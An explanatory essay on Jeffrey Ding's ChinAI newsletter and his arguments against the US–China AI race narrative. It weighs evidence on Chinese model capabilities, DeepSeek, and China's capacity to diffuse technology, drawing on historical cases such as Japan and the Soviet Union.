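# ChinAI and Jeffrey Ding's Skepticism of the US–China AI Race Narrative

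## The newsletter, its author and the account it disputes

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and comments on it. He began it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford. He has since become a prominent critic of the race narrative, the view that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win decisively, probably soon. Much of his evidence comes from the texts he translates. He has also made his case in academic work and in two appearances before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), which advises Congress.

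Ding holds that Western accounts overestimate Chinese AI and that China is weaker at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it. The second claim draws on his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He also expects the competition to last for decades and to depend on adoption, with no finish line. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For instance, Chinese laboratories might be as good as their admirers think even if the country's factories and hospitals are slow to use what the laboratories produce.

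### A newsletter of translations

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three and kept up his Chinese at a weekend school in an apartment basement. He studied the language again at the University of Iowa, then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. He described the newsletter's origins in a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview from about early 2021, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then a new research group at Oxford, wanted interns, preferably ones who read Chinese. Ding joined, started a report on China's AI development, and kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had studied. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a think tank under China's industry ministry. He translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues. The emails became weekly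 and grew into ChinAI.

ChinAI had more than 4,000 subscribers in 2019, according to the USCC's biography of Ding as a witness that year. It passed 10,000 in the spring of 2022, as he noted in *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, and had more than 12,000 by the time of the USCC's 2023 biography. The number later rose above 17,000, according to Ding's website. Every subscriber gets the same text, and those who can afford it pay voluntarily. In 2022 a little over 180 people did, fewer than one reader in fifty.

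Ding calls the *ChinAI Newsletter* "(sometimes) weekly", but its archive shows an issue almost every week in the spring of 2026. His subjects that spring included a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, AI surveillance in Chinese universities, and industry gossip about unpaid training fees. Some issues are his own essays, such as *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), in which he disputes a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic. Others are roundups. In issue #365, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the summer of 2026, he previews ten recent Chinese articles and asks readers to vote on which he should translate next, giving extra weight to the votes of paying subscribers.

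Ding is drawn to what he calls "unsexy AI". As an example, he told McKinsey's interviewer about an article on a company in Chengdu and the use of computer vision to catch defects on a knife production line. He said leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. He thought such work was as important as facial recognition but far less likely to make the front page.

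ChinAI's premise is that Chinese readers follow Western AI work more closely than Western readers follow Chinese work. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyze major Western reports and research results within a day or two. Very little Chinese work is translated and analyzed for Western readers. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey, said that many Chinese developers read English-language papers and even help write them, while few Western practitioners can follow work in Chinese, even when it is public. Chui's co-host compared this imbalance to a one-way mirror. Ding works mostly from public sources such as trade journalism, company essays, blog posts and government white papers. In *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, he advised anyone who wants to understand China to read "the stuff that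 smart Chinese people are reading and writing".

The imbalance is smaller than it was in 2018, and specialists who do not read Chinese now have several sources. ChinaTalk, another newsletter, translated an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive in November 2024, before most Americans had heard of the company, according to its *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) comes from Scout, a search tool for Chinese-language technology news. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, has started its own bulletin, introduced in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*.

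### One issue in detail

In issue #323, *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* (2025), for example, Ding translated a text by the Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese commentator on business and technology. The institute argues that China's internet giants are rapidly becoming marginal in the AI race with the United States, a claim that would surprise most readers in Washington.

Jinduan's main evidence was capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers. Over five years, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent 5.36 trillion RMB (roughly $750 billion), while seven Chinese internet companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, spent 630 billion RMB (roughly $88 billion). The ratio of Chinese to American spending went from 1:6 in 2020 to 1:10 by 2024. Jinduan also put the share of companies that had adopted AI at 78% in the United States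 and no more than 15% in China. It argued that the gaps in investment and adoption reinforce each other, because data centers earn less where few firms use AI, and companies then build fewer of them.

Jinduan called US export controls, the explanation many American readers would expect, an excuse. These rules keep the most advanced chips out of China. It noted that in 2024 Tencent spent 168.1 billion RMB on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment, more than double its capital expenditure. Ding thought the excuse had some logic, since a company that cannot count on getting chips will hesitate to plan data centers around them.

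He then checked the numbers. He traced the 78% to a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, and added that more than 80% of companies in the same report saw no material contribution to earnings from generative AI. He could not confirm the 15%. Jinduan also gave no source for its claim that American AI models had over a billion weekly users and Chinese models about 70 million. He found it odd that the list of Chinese companies left out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That omission makes the Chinese total too low, and not all of the spending on either side goes to AI, but the investment gap is so wide that it would probably remain after correcting for both. The adoption gap is less certain because, without a source for the Chinese figure, nobody can tell whether the two percentages measure the same thing.

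Ding was also cautious because he classes the article as "techlore", a genre of long, epic pieces in which company leaders are heroes fighting for the commanding heights of the economy. Techlore writers are often techno-nationalists with experience in the industry, and they often give no sources. Ding had mostly stopped translating such pieces, but he made an exception for this one because Huxiu, a well-known Chinese platform, had carried it, it had drawn 80,000 views in a few days, and it contrasted sharply with what he hears in Washington.

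Those are good reasons to translate a text, but they don't make its claims reliable. Issue #323 is solid evidence that a pessimistic account of Chinese AI was circulating in China and finding a large audience, but poor evidence that 15% is the right number. A nationalist who wants Tencent to build more data centers has a strong incentive to make the gap look frightening, much as an American executive who wants a defense contract has one to make it look small.

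The way ChinAI's articles are selected also makes it an unreliable measure of the balance of Chinese opinion. Ding picks ten candidates from his usual sources, and his English-speaking readers vote on which to translate. One such vote led to the translation in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Jinduan's article also fits Ding's own argument that China is slow to adopt technology, though he does publish material that points the other way. The roundup of summer 2026 that dismissed reports of DeepSeek training its latest model entirely on Chinese chips also reported that another company, Meituan, had now done this with a trillion-parameter model, on a cluster of 50,000 chips. Ding wrote in 2022 that newsletters with one dominant voice can do harm if they grow too big.

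### The race narrative and the people who hold it

The Commission heard testimony from Ding in 2019 and 2023, and it has also made one of the most official statements of the race narrative. Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade with China. According to the USCC's *About Us* page, it has twelve members, three appointed by each of the four party leaders in the House and Senate, and it holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the Commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

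That comparison implies a finish line, with one country acquiring something before the other. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover" in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). His colleague Jacob Helberg said in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. Alvin Graylin, a critic who grants that the underlying concerns are genuine, summarizes the belief in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as the idea that whoever crosses the line first "wins a permanent strategic advantage".

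The narrative also depends on China being close, or at least able to catch up. Tarun Chhabra, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee that China's Communist Party knows where it is behind and is "mobilizing vast national resources to try to catch up and surpass us" (Chhabra's 2025 testimony). Trump administration officials have been less consistent about how far behind China is. In clips that open Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially". These statements can both be true if the American lead is large but easy to lose.

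Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper that provoked Ding's essay, gives the fullest recent argument that a lead of months would matter for decades. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead and thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acts soon. It argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its algorithms, which lets it get more out of every chip. This cycle speeds up as AI models take over more of the research and help build their successors. In Anthropic's account, better models then speed up work on semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials, and an army can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic illustrates the stakes with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Had a Chinese laboratory built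 such a model first, it argues, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

Anthropic's argument is serious and more careful than the slogans. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and it counts domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition. But it still claims a short window and a lasting lead, which Ding disputes most directly.

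Many of the most vocal proponents of the AI race narrative have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American alarm to 2017, when China's government announced its aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. The article is useful as a history of these interests, though they don't make the warnings wrong. It is openly hostile to the narrative, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder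 also paid for some of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped the Biden administration's policy.

People who describe a race also disagree about the prize. For the Commission, it was AGI. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is a matter of market share and could happen without AGI. In an interview with McKinsey, Ding asked, "What are we racing for?" He said that people who speak of a race may have military power in mind, or economic growth, or several things at once, and that they seldom specify which.

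He also objected to the phrase "arms race" because he regards AI not as a weapon but as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and finds uses across most of the economy. His standard example is electricity, and he pointed out that nobody would speak of an electricity arms race. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace the central steam engine, which drove every machine in the building through shafts and belts. Then they gave each group of machines its own motor. They could remove the belts and change the factory's layout only once every machine had its own motor, and workers had to learn new skills along the way. The process took decades, and the surge in American productivity that Ding credits to electricity came in the 1920s.

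## Is Chinese AI overestimated?

Ding has argued since ChinAI's first year that China is further behind the United States in AI than Western observers think. He made the claim in the newsletter's first-anniversary issue in spring 2019, by which time he had published 48 issues, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). "Western observers consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities," Ding wrote. He blamed sensational journalism, interest groups that exaggerate on purpose, and a poor understanding of what engineers at Chinese companies were doing.

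The claim that Chinese AI is overestimated is about observers as well as China. People could overestimate China's AI even if it were very good. Showing that they do requires comparing someone's actual estimate with a measurement.

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding recalled that many Westerners assumed China was already a leader in AI because of its 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. Prominent figures called the plan a Sputnik moment. But China presumably had not reached its 2030 goal when it set it in 2017. In a 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding had also argued that Chinese AI policy is less centralized than outsiders believe, because ministries, local governments and companies pursue different goals. If he is right, the plan was weak evidence even of what China would attempt.

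Ding told Fortune in July 2019 that reports of a Chinese lead in AI patents and papers left out how often researchers outside China cited them. Those researchers cited American patents and papers more often, which suggested to him that the Chinese ones might be of lower quality.

Observers also mistook announcements for working products. Ding's example was Wu Dao 2.0, a very large model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021. Many people saw it as a symbol of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", he told Asterisk. Two years later nobody talked about it, and its makers had released no paper and no public interface for outsiders to try it. He also mentioned Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's rival to ChatGPT. It fits less well because it was a real product, and Ding's complaint was that it did worse than ChatGPT on many language benchmarks.

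The anniversary issue gives an example of what Ding thought observers were missing. The previous year, news outlets had reported that China's technology giants were spending more on AI than Silicon Valley. Ding pointed to an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed insiders at Tencent. Li found that Tencent's algorithms profiled users very imprecisely because departments treated customer data as their private property. The department that ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could not get the WeChat team's data. Li also called the number of engineers working only on better algorithms "pitifully few". His essay covers a single company, so it can't establish how good China's AI industry is as a whole, but it does show why spending is a poor measure of that.

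### Taking "AI" apart

Ding first appeared before the Commission on June 7, 2019. Thea Lee, co-chairing the session with Robin Cleveland, cited the 2030 plan and said that China was already applying AI in ways that challenged American interests, according to the transcript of the Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Cleveland warned that China's AI plan was also part of its program of military-civil fusion, which links companies and universities to the armed forces. Neither said how good Chinese AI was, and they had called Ding and two other witnesses, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, to help them assess it.

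Ding's answer began with what he calls the AI abstraction problem. People use "AI" for face recognition, translation, drone control and much else, and treat all of it as one thing. A claim that China "leads in AI" is then impossible to test, because the speaker hasn't said what China leads in. To avoid this, his testimony, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared China and the United States by scientific inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry (foundations, technology and applications), and by subfield, such as computer vision and language processing.

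These were his main figures on inputs and outputs:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the country's AI patents also filed abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of its AI papers, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Share of the world's AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software | 13% | 66% |

Ding concluded from these measures that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology, but each measure has weaknesses. A company that sells only in China has little reason to pay for a patent abroad, however good its invention. The count of experts depends on who qualifies as one. The figures for patents and citations are averages, which can hide a large amount of good work. If China filed eight times as many AI patents as the United States, the two countries would have the same number filed abroad, even with China filing 4%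 of its patents abroad and the United States 32%. Still, all four measures favor the United States by wide margins, and their separate flaws are unlikely to all skew the results in the same direction, so Ding's conclusion was sound for 2019.

Dividing the industry into layers also revealed a weakness that is not apparent from product launches. In the anniversary issue, Ding cited a Huxiu writer who argued that only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI". The writer thought China's technology giants had built a top-heavy industry in which few companies made the underlying chips and deep learning frameworks, the software used to build models. A later survey of computer vision researchers and students supported this. Ding told Asterisk that, as of 2021, only about 3% said they would use a Chinese framework, and the vast majority of Chinese researchers used the American frameworks PyTorch and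 TensorFlow. He added that Huawei had since trained a model called Pangu with its own framework and chips.

Computer vision stood out among the subfields. Security companies made up the largest group in one consulting firm's list of China's top 100 AI companies, and two of the most successful face recognition startups, SenseTime and Megvii, were involved in the state's surveillance of Xinjiang. But Ding warned against assuming too much even here, because the limits of face recognition, the price of cameras and a shortage of computing power made it hard to track people continuously in real time.

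Some of the evidence can't be clearly divided by country. The work of Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing, could fairly be credited to either China or the United States. The laboratory did important research for Microsoft, but it had also trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies.

A dozen separate comparisons do not give an overall verdict, because somebody still has to decide which of them matter most. Large language models have also slightly weakened the case for separate comparisons, because one model now translates, writes software and answers questions about images. Comparing two models therefore covers much more of "AI" than it could have in 2019, but it still leaves out chips, robots and most of what factories use.

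### A lag of two years

Ding and Jenny Xiao reviewed 26 large language models that Chinese laboratories had produced between 2020 and 2022. They found that the first Chinese models to perform as well as OpenAI's GPT-3 on various benchmarks came out one and a half to two years after it.

Ding attributed the lag to incentives. OpenAI and DeepMind had the freedom to spend years on work with no obvious product, whereas the best Chinese laboratories, at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet commercial targets. They could justify a large project only after somebody else had shown it would work.

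He also doubted that more computing power would be enough to catch up. In his view, ChatGPT improved on GPT-3 mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Ding had seen no Chinese paper that used this method to train a large language model. He admitted that he might have missed one, since the study stopped in 2022, and that the general principle looked easy to copy. But he suspected that making the method work took practical knowledge that can't be learned from a paper.

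Censorship was another obstacle. Chinese rules make companies responsible for politically sensitive content, and a chatbot can say almost anything. Ding expected companies would need an additional filter on their models' answers, which he called a huge burden. He thought they might turn to business software instead, and he agreed with his interviewer that most consumers would then hardly notice Chinese language models.

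Toner, Xiao and Ding applied findings of this kind to American regulation in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess," published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. They argued that Chinese models were well behind and relied heavily on foreign research, so the United States could regulate its own AI companies without giving China the lead. That was a fair reply to people who said that any regulation at all would lose the race. But a law lasts for many years, so the argument held only if the lag lasted too. A study of how long China took to match GPT-3 could not show that it would take as long to match the next important model.

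### DeepSeek and the gap today

In late January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged R1 to be on a par with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, to be on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and previewed o1 that September. V3 came out in December 2024. By the measure Ding and Xiao had used for GPT-3, the lag was now much shorter, at about four months for reasoning models and seven for non-reasoning models.

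R1 was also strong in the area where Ding had seen a weakness. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, attributes the abilities of R1 and other new Chinese models to reinforcement learning, clever engineering and an innovative use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs at a time. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning relied largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and less on human ratings. R1 therefore shows that Chinese laboratories could make the sort of conceptual and engineering advances Ding thought they lacked, though it does not prove that they had mastered the exact method he found missing.

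His remark in the same interview that open-source techniques "aren't available to Chinese companies right now" has held up worst. It was already hard to reconcile with his own point that Chinese researchers mostly used PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are both open source. Since then, DeepSeek, Alibaba (with Qwen) and Moonshot AI (with Kimi) have released models that anyone can download and modify. The American search company Perplexity retrained a version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship and offered it to customers, as Ding noted in May 2026, and later let subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

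The expected shift away from consumer chatbots did not happen either. In March 2025 Ding covered a test of whether 23 Chinese platforms labeled AI-generated content. The platforms included consumer assistants from DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot. Censorship surely burdens these companies, but it did not keep them out of the consumer market.

American models are still ahead. Anthropic estimates the lead at no less than several months. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so it has a motive to describe the lead as real but easy to lose. Its estimate is nonetheless close to the intervals for o1 and GPT-4o. Chinese laboratories have also steadily released new models. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was prominent enough in the summer of 2026 to feature in the introduction to Stanford FSI's podcast episode *Anthropic,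 OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

A gap in months is an imperfect measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones. When models improve quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of ability, so a six-month lag in 2026 may matter more than one in 2020 did. Public comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have not released. But the gap between released models has narrowed since Ding and Xiao measured it, and China still has not taken the lead that people worried about in 2019.

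### Who has been wrong since

Gregory and Hammond argue in the journal American Affairs that Americans instead underestimated China. The stock market's response to DeepSeek supports them. According to Mok, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. Investors would have had less reason to panic if they had already believed that Chinese laboratories were nearly level with American ones. Part of the shock came because DeepSeek's R1 suggested that good models might need fewer expensive chips than people had assumed, but investors had not expected that from a Chinese company either.

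The case that Chinese language models are underestimated is now stronger than the case that they are overestimated, and it applies to some of Ding's own judgments from 2023. He was right that Wu Dao 2.0 and Ernie Bot did not deserve the excitement, but he too readily assumed that the weaknesses he found in the models of 2020 to 2022 would last.

Ding has since changed his emphasis. In his May 2026 reply to Anthropic, he considers what would follow if Chinese models were close to American ones, rather than arguing that they are far behind, and denies that China would then win on adoption. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Ding calls this assumption unfounded, but his rebuttal is thin. He cites an article on the harm that Anthropic's broad language could do to American developers, and notes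 that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. Neither point is evidence of how much Chinese laboratories learned from American models. If they learned a great deal, benchmark scores would make them look more inventive than they are.

Ding's older warning still applies to much else. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding translated an account of the Chinese computing industry in 2025 by the technology outlet Leiphone. It described the "all-in-one machine", a product that drew great excitement early that year but was a thing of the past four months later. A March 2025 issue covered the question of whether Chinese chips could run DeepSeek's models at all, and linked to an article reporting that for some of them there was "no end in sight" to the wait for the full version. An April 2026 issue dealt with overhyped "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other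 machines. Much of the hype in these cases was Chinese, so Westerners are not the only ones who mistake announcements for working products.

Plans and patent counts mislead people less about Chinese language models than they used to, because anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. Outsiders cannot test chips they cannot buy or military systems they never see. For these, they still have to rely on plans, patent counts and announcements, and can easily make the mistakes Ding described in 2019.

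## Diffusion capacity and whether China lacks it

Ding claims that China is slow to spread technology through its economy. He distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt advances across its economy, whichever country made them first. A country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity is far weaker than its innovation capacity. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that debates about China's rise dwell on invention and should give more weight to adoption.

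The two capacities usually go together. In his written testimony to the Commission, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) noted that the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it, and that others often lack unwritten know-how. But latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than its inventors do, and Ding cited an estimate that 93% of rich countries' productivity gains come from knowledge that originated abroad.

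A policy can also help one capacity at the expense of the other. Ding gave the example of intellectual property in the hearing transcript *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Educating and Training the Next Generation Workforce* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023). Strong protection rewards inventors but makes everyone else wait longer to copy them.

His model case of a diffusion deficit is the Soviet Union, which he describes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet in one comparison of nine areas of technology, the country ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them.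 The CIA concluded in 1969 that the average technology in use in the Soviet Union was worse than that in the United States or Western Europe in every major branch of industry. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

Ding told the Commission that the Soviet Union was slow to spread technology because it was not a market economy, and that a return to central planning would be China's biggest obstacle. China has a large private sector whose companies compete hard, so by Ding's reasoning its diffusion deficit should be much smaller than the Soviet one.

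### How a technology makes a country powerful

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, starts with the arrival of a general-purpose technology. He told The Wire China that such a technology has its full effect only once other technologies have changed to fit it. Several advanced economies usually compete to develop one, and no country keeps it to itself for long.

The countries then have to adapt the technology to mines, banks, hospitals and thousands of other workplaces. A few brilliant inventors can't do this alone, so a country needs many ordinary engineers who understand the technology well enough to apply it. Ding calls the education and training systems that produce them skill infrastructure. Where it is good, adoption spreads between sectors. Productivity then rises across most of the economy, though often only after decades, and the country outgrows its rivals. When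 Kuo asked him for a summary in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), Ding said that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on having good channels between "their Silicon Valleys and their Iowa Cities."

In leading-sector theory, by contrast, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits while its near-monopoly lasts. A government that believes this will fund elite laboratories and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad, while one that believes Ding will care more about how many towns have a college that teaches the new skills.

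Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain led the first because mechanization spread widely through its industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that held night lectures. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much of this history persuasive but raised several objections. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued that the theory is of little use for the present because nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replied that researchers have methods for doing this, though imperfect ones. One is to find patents that use vocabulary related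 to a technology and count how many technical classes they fall into. A high count suggests that the technology is finding uses in many fields.

Drezner's objection is a serious problem for anyone choosing between, say, AI and green energy as the technology of the century. It matters less in the dispute over the race narrative, because both sides expect AI to be used across the economy.

Drezner also complained that the book leaves out politics. Adopting a technology creates losers as well as winners, and Ding wrote little about how governments handle them. Ding largely conceded the point. He suggested that diffusion policies are hard to sustain because their benefits are spread over many people, whereas a policy that favors one industry has a small, concentrated group of winners to defend it. He also thought that decentralized countries might be better at building skill infrastructure because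 they can respond faster when employers need different skills. If he is right, this somewhat favors China, since he argued in 2018 that Chinese AI policy was less centralized than outsiders believed.

### Japan and the computer

The US–Japan rivalry of the 1980s and 1990s is the most useful of Ding's cases because the two theories imply different outcomes. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new, fast-growing industries. If leading-sector theory were right, Japan should then have taken the economic lead.

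Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding attributes this to the computer, the general-purpose technology of the period, which spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through the Japanese one. American universities set up computer science degrees and trained a broad pool of people who could write and adapt software. Japan made excellent electronic products, but its service industries, which employ much of the workforce in any rich country, did not change enough to raise national productivity. American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

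Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other contributors to the roundtable, thought the Japanese case strongly supported Ding's argument. In most countries, early dominance of an industry and wide adoption of its technology go together, so it is hard to tell which makes the country rich. Japan had the early dominance without the wide adoption. Ding also tests statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those with better training in software engineering computerized more.

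David Kang, of the University of Southern California, doubted that Japan's failure needed this explanation. He pointed out that Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could have matched American total output only with much higher output per person. He also blamed complacency, and thought Japan's growth of only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019 had more to do with its unwillingness to make economic reforms than with computers. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match its total output.

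Ding answered that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that population is the wrong measure. By his figures, Japan was a real challenger in the early 1990s, when its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. Today China's total output is around 65% of America's, and its output per person is much further behind.

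But Ding's two figures for Japan, 71% of America's total output and 85% of its output per person, can't be on the same basis. He puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of the output per person would have given Japan only a little over 40% of America's total output. The 71% is probably based on market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong, while the 85% is corrected for differences in prices. With that correction, China's economy is already larger than America's, while Japan's was never close to that size.

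Kang is therefore right that Japan is a poor guide to whether China can overtake the United States in total output. Japan's experience is more useful for judging whether dominating a few industries makes a whole economy productive, which is where Ding disagrees with leading-sector theory. Japan's smaller population doesn't weaken that comparison. Ding's reply did not address Kang's point about reform, and one case can't show whether slow reform or slow computerization did more harm.

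Kang also cited the book's figure that gains in efficiency, rather than additional workers and machines, accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Kang took this as a sign that China could keep innovating. The figure also weakens the case for a diffusion deficit, because China was then far behind the richest countries and much of its gain must have come from adopting what others had invented. Part of the gain came from market reforms and from farm workers moving to factories, so the figure doesn't prove that China was especially good at spreading technology, but a country that was bad at it would have struggled to sustain such gains for thirty years.

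### Averaging ranks

Ding's main statistical evidence that China has a diffusion deficit comes from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization and two universities. The index ranks 131 economies on roughly 80 indicators. Ding selected some that measure innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, and others that measure diffusion capacity, such as the strength of links between universities and businesses. He then averaged a country's world ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

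| Average world rank | China | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |

China ranks almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind it in diffusion. Both countries rank lower in diffusion than in innovation, the United States by 15 places and China by more than twice as many.

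China's average rank depends on which indicators are included, and its ranks on individual indicators vary widely. It came first in the share of companies that offer formal training and 100th in net inflows of foreign investment. Either could count as a sign of diffusion capacity, since training spreads skills and foreign companies bring technology with them. Suppose the diffusion group had ten indicators averaging 47.2. Adding the training indicator would improve China's average to 43.0, while adding foreign investment instead would worsen it to 52.0. A few such choices could remove much of the gap with the United States or widen it, depending on how the United States ranked on the same indicators. Ding listed his indicators in a table, so other researchers can check his choices.

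The data are a bigger problem. The Global Innovation Index had no Chinese figures for education spending or for the share of graduates in science and engineering, both of which matter for skill infrastructure. China's rank for links between universities and businesses came from a 2017 opinion survey, and its rank for company training used data from 2011. Also, countries 20 places apart in the rankings may have nearly the same score if many others are bunched between them.

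Ding supported the averages with direct evidence of slow adoption. He told the Commission that China's successes with mobile payments and high-speed rail were exceptions. He cited a 2017 report in which China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also cited Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020 to show that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, smart sensors, industrial software and industrial robots. The claim about robots is badly out of date, because China installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined in each year from 2021 to 2024.

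China also does better in later editions of the index. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) ranks it 5th for infrastructure, up from 36th in 2020, and 44th for institutions, up from 62nd. Some movements of this kind come from changes in the index's method, and the infrastructure category also includes energy use and environmental performance, so the rise does not measure technology adoption alone. Even so, the 2020 averages are not a reliable description of China now.

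Ding's evidence has also changed. In 2019 he relied mainly on patents, citations and counts of experts to show that China was behind, and these largely measure innovation capacity. By 2023 he was telling the Commission that China's innovation rank was close to America's and that its weakness was in diffusion. The two testimonies therefore support different claims. The historical argument for watching diffusion doesn't depend on China's scores, so Ding had good reason to use it once he had worked it out, though a skeptic could say that he changed measures when China began to do well on the old ones.

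In September 2023, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, both that China was years behind in language models and that it had a diffusion deficit. Strictly, a country that is behind in both inventing and adopting language models doesn't have a diffusion deficit in that field.

### Who can train the engineers

Wei and Solingen thought the book's argument risked being circular. If a researcher identifies good skill infrastructure by looking at which countries adopted a technology widely, that infrastructure can't then explain the adoption. They wanted Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. He admitted that he hadn't, and that the institutions in his cases had changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. But he said they all served the same function, which was to broaden engineering knowledge and make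 it more systematic.

For AI, Ding has a measure of diffusion capacity that doesn't depend on the outcome. He counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159. Ding offered this as a correction to studies that count computer science graduates, of whom China has a great many, without measuring how well they are taught. In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he calls this criterion a baseline for a university that can train "average AI engineers."

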